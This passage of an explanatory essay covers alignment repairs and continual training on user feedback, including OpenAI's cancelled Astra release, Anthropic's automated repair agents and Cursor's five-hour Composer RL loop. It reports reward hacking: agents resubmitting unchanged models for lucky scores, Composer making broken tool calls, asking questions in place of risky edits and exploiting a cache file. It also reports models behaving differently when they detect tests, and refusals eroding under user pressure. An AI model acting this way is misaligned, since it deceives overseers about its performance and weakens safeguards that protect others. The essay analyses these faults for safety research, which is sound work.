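OpenAI decided to keep the base model, investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after announcing the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the new version is better at professional work and produces documents that follow users' directions more closely. The article includes no test results for deception or unauthorised actions, so it gives little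 idea of how well the repair worked.

### Letting AI agents search for repairs

OpenAI's accounts show what can go wrong with a repair, but they don't compare several methods on the same fault. Anthropic ran that kind of comparison on a large scale by having AI agents look for repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Each failure was paired with one open-weight model of about 2 to 7 billion weights.

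Five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and saw its scores before trying again. It could not train the model on answers from a stronger one. Each score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

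A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. So a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Deception was among the easier failures, with an average of 85% across several runs. Sycophancy was much harder, and the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparison runs.

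These scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts and some attempts benefit from luck. Better evidence comes from a test the agents never saw, on which the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations the researchers ran with Petri, an automated auditing tool.

Some repairs combined training with editing. For jailbreaks, agents used safety fine-tuning and also edited the activation direction associated with refusal. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and Anthropic explains that agents used activation steering to help produce those answers. Steering can have side effects on other behaviours, but here it is needed only while the model writes training examples, and developers can discard bad examples before training.

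Across all failures, 74% of the methods used answers from the model being repaired. This fits the earlier evidence that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting, but the agents also had few alternatives because they were not allowed to use stronger models as teachers.

### How much other behaviour survived

To protect general abilities, the researchers tested knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient, since a model could fall from 60% to 52% on a 500-question test and still pass because the intervals would overlap slightly. Anthropic also acknowledges that accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

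The rule for repairing a single failure did not cover the other nine, so a method could have reduced sycophancy but worsened privacy without being rejected. Chen and colleagues recognise that repairing one failure can make another worse. In further experiments on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, they had the agents repair all ten failures together.

They applied the strictest checks when Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it recognise more often that it was being tested. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of around 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full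 alignment training, had closed 72%.

That is a striking result for so few examples, but it's less secure than the results on the small models, because the 65% is a score on the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, whereas the small models also had to improve on a test that the agents had never seen. The 72% comes from training meant to cover many more behaviours than these ten, so the comparison doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace that training.

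The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods was among those reported as the best.

The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title sensibly limits the claim to failures researchers already know how to measure. In April 2025, researchers could already measure sycophancy, but OpenAI's launch tests did not yet do so. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a deployed model may well go through in its next update.

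## Cursor's coding model retrained every five hours

A repair has to survive the next round of training, and for one coding model that round can be only five hours away. The company Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in model, Composer, that reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains Composer on the reactions of the people using it. One cycle has five steps:

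1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to users and collects billions of tokens of their interactions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of automatic tests, including CursorBench, the company's own coding benchmark.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

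The whole cycle takes about five hours, whereas Meta's took weeks. Cursor does this in addition to much more training in simulated coding environments. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but training on real sessions avoids the errors of simulating the user, which is harder.

Real sessions can't replace simulation, though. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from. A failed experiment in simulation also wastes only computing time rather than a user's time.

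Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's product page still described the training loop in August, but neither announcement mentions the loop, so it may not run in the same form today.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user has a probability *p* of accepting, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

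$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

So the model gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, they would have rejected 70 of every 100, and the new model would have cut those 70 rejections to about 49.

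### Why the loop needs speed and large batches

To raise the average reward, *J*, training follows its gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does and *R* is the reward. The average, 𝔼, is over actions that the current policy takes. Once training has changed the weights, the existing data come from an older policy and the formula no longer holds exactly. Cursor can get on-policy data only by deploying the new version and waiting for people to use it. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

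Composer's five-hour cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The controlled experiments found that on-policy data also tends to cause less forgetting.

Large batches are necessary because each real session is weak evidence. In simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, as GRPO does. A user's request produces only one attempt, so if the user is unhappy, the developer can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was unusually hard.

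If half of all sessions earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, the average reward has a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 sessions and 0.05 points over a million. The gradient is also an average over sessions, so its noise shrinks in the same way. A support company with 10,000 messages a day would collect about 2,100 in five hours, for a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too large to reliably detect an update that improved one answer in a hundred.

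Cassano says the loop also leaves the graphics processors idle for long periods because training has to wait for each new batch. He expects the cycle to get longer again as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will take longer to respond.

### The A/B results

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with users of Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

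These are the company's own figures, and it didn't publish confidence intervals, sample sizes, starting rates or the number of updates that produced the gains. If the percentages are relative and users had previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. That would be a useful improvement across many users, but few individuals would notice it.

The exact reward isn't public either. If it includes the measures used in the A/B test, the results show that training improved the measures it optimized, which is weaker evidence that the model became more useful.

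### Broken tool calls

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call counts as 0. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but explaining them doesn't require intention. Each failed attempt lowers the probability of a genuine attempt. Because probabilities sum to one, broken calls become more likely even though training never rewards them.

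Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. The company doesn't say how it noticed the problem.

A penalty at the end of a session can still do little to correct a single mistake, because one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction used for a later model. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce probabilities closer to those without the hint, for that turn only.

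### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose the reward for an edit is 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, and the reward for a question is 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an average reward of −0.2, so asking a question gives a higher reward.

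Tab's reward has the same structure, which makes sense for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can carry on typing, but someone who has asked Composer to change the code still needs the change if it makes no edit. In this example, Composer would at least make any edit that was more likely than not to succeed. Because of a quirk that Cursor doesn't explain, the incentive in its actual reward never reversed. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

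Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. The reward can't simply penalise the model for asking clarifying questions, because some requests are ambiguous. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists one test that uses ambiguous requests and another that uses questions from users that the model should answer without editing code.

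The same fault could have improved two of the measures in the A/B test. If a model avoids risky edits, a larger share of the edits it does make will probably persist, and asking a question is usually quicker than changing several files. The editing rate would help to rule this out, but the published results don't include it.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when training on real users, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't resolve the problem of reward hacking, which arises precisely when the reward doesn't capture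 what users want.

Neither of their examples clearly supports the argument. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example, so the annoyance couldn't affect the reward. Monitoring revealed the excess of clarifying questions, and the post doesn't mention complaints.

Monitoring also catches faults in simulated training. In one simulated task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program, and it worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor used automated monitoring tools to find this and similar tricks. During Composer 2's simulated training, staff also noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, and added rewards to discourage such habits. In the cases where Cursor explains how it caught a fault, somebody was examining the model's behaviour as well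 as its score.

User feedback is most useful for faults that users can see quickly. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole can stay hidden for months. Suppose users keep 90% of login pages written in a simple but insecure way and 85% of those written securely. The insecure version would earn more reward on average, and nobody would have reported a bug. The simulated booking assistant in the study by Williams and colleagues exploited the same weakness. Longer tasks may help a little because users will judge a finished result, but only if the fault shows up in that result.

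A user may also notice and like model behaviour that harms somebody else. Subramani and Arike's *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* introduces a 2026 series of forum posts on models that keep learning in use. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, cites an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. The student is satisfied, but the teacher has no say in the reward. A programmer could likewise be pleased with code that sends spam or secretly collects data from an app's users, and more accurate feedback from that programmer would only strengthen the behaviour.

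Careful judgements do not remove the problem either, because a model can bias preference data drawn from its own outputs, as *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows.

Cursor's argument therefore holds for faults that users notice, dislike and can report through the reward. The company needs separate tests for hidden faults and harm to others.

### Safety tests on a changing model

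Most safety testing assumes a fixed model. Developers train the model and freeze its weights, evaluators test it, and users receive that same version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that test results stop being valid if the weights keep changing. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects its work. After six months, the original report no longer describes the model people are using. Chan likewise warns in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model.

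Cursor's loop is less extreme than the Oxford example, because each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it and goes through tests before release. But Cursor could replace the model every five hours, or 144 times in 30 days. Experts can't study each version for days or weeks before it is replaced, so Cursor has to rely mostly on fast automatic tests.

Those tests may miss harmful changes in the model's behaviour. Besides CursorBench, *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists tests of ambiguous requests, instruction-following, unwanted edits, code quality and responses to interruptions. A model could pass all of these and still have become more willing to write malware. Cursor may also run safety tests that it hasn't described.

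The Oxford analysis describes a plausible way for refusals to weaken without an attack. Some users object when the model refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate purpose, such as testing their own company's security. If training rewards the model for satisfying users, it will usually reward giving in after an objection. Over thousands of conversations, the model refuses less and less, even when the person objecting is lying.

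Small changes of this kind can pass every individual check. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and each update raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 500 requests has a standard error of about one point, so it can't detect a single update's effect. After 144 updates, the rate would be 19.4%. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss the whole increase, but comparing it with a fixed, fully evaluated version would eventually reveal it.

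Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates, it will flag about seven of the 144. A company that relaxes the test to avoid these delays will let more real regressions through. It could instead rerun the test on flagged versions with new prompts.

Another weakness of repeated testing is that a model may learn to recognise tests. The Oxford analysis suggests that a model could become more cautious when a request looks like a formal evaluation. Similarly, Cassano reports that models in Cursor's training sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it. Cursor tries to make its tests realistic by running them with a copy of the production software. This should help, but the requests themselves could still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

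### Limiting and reversing drift

One of the Oxford proposals is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from its evaluated version before it needs a new evaluation. Choosing what to measure is the hard part. KL divergence predicted forgetting better than the size of the weight change did in the controlled experiments, but an average over ordinary use can hide a large change in rare cases. If a model goes from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 1%, the divergence on those requests is about 4.5 nats. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, those requests add only 0.00045 nats to the average. A useful bound would need separate measurements on safety-critical prompts.

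The Oxford analysis also recommends detailed logs of what a model learned from each round, which would matter after an incident. If a Cursor user reported a dangerous edit two days later, the company might already have released nine newer versions. It would need to know which version produced the edit and which training data shaped that version. Rollback is harder too, because gradual drift may have no single bad update to undo. Returning to a version from a month ago would also remove a month of improvements.

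Updating so often does help safety in one way, because developers can correct a newly discovered fault within hours. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that alignment training is normally the last training a model receives before release, but no longer comes last when the model is then trained on user rewards. It suggests partly making up for this with a small amount of character training (training in the values and manner that the developer wants) before each redeployment, and cites Cursor's loop as a possible template. This seems worth trying, but added safety data improved test scores more than behaviour in the study by Williams and colleagues, so developers would need to check how the character training affects behaviour it didn't cover.

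*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another post in the series, describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to evaluate how a model changes as it learns. Evaluators would run the learning process through many simulated sessions before release, then train a second model to predict how behaviour will change. For Composer, evaluators could run 100 update cycles with simulated users who argue with refusals, and measure compliance after each cycle.

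Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in early data might lead to very different models, in which case a few test runs would be a poor guide to the real run. The test would also require simulated users to behave like real ones, and Cursor began training on real sessions because it found users so hard to simulate.
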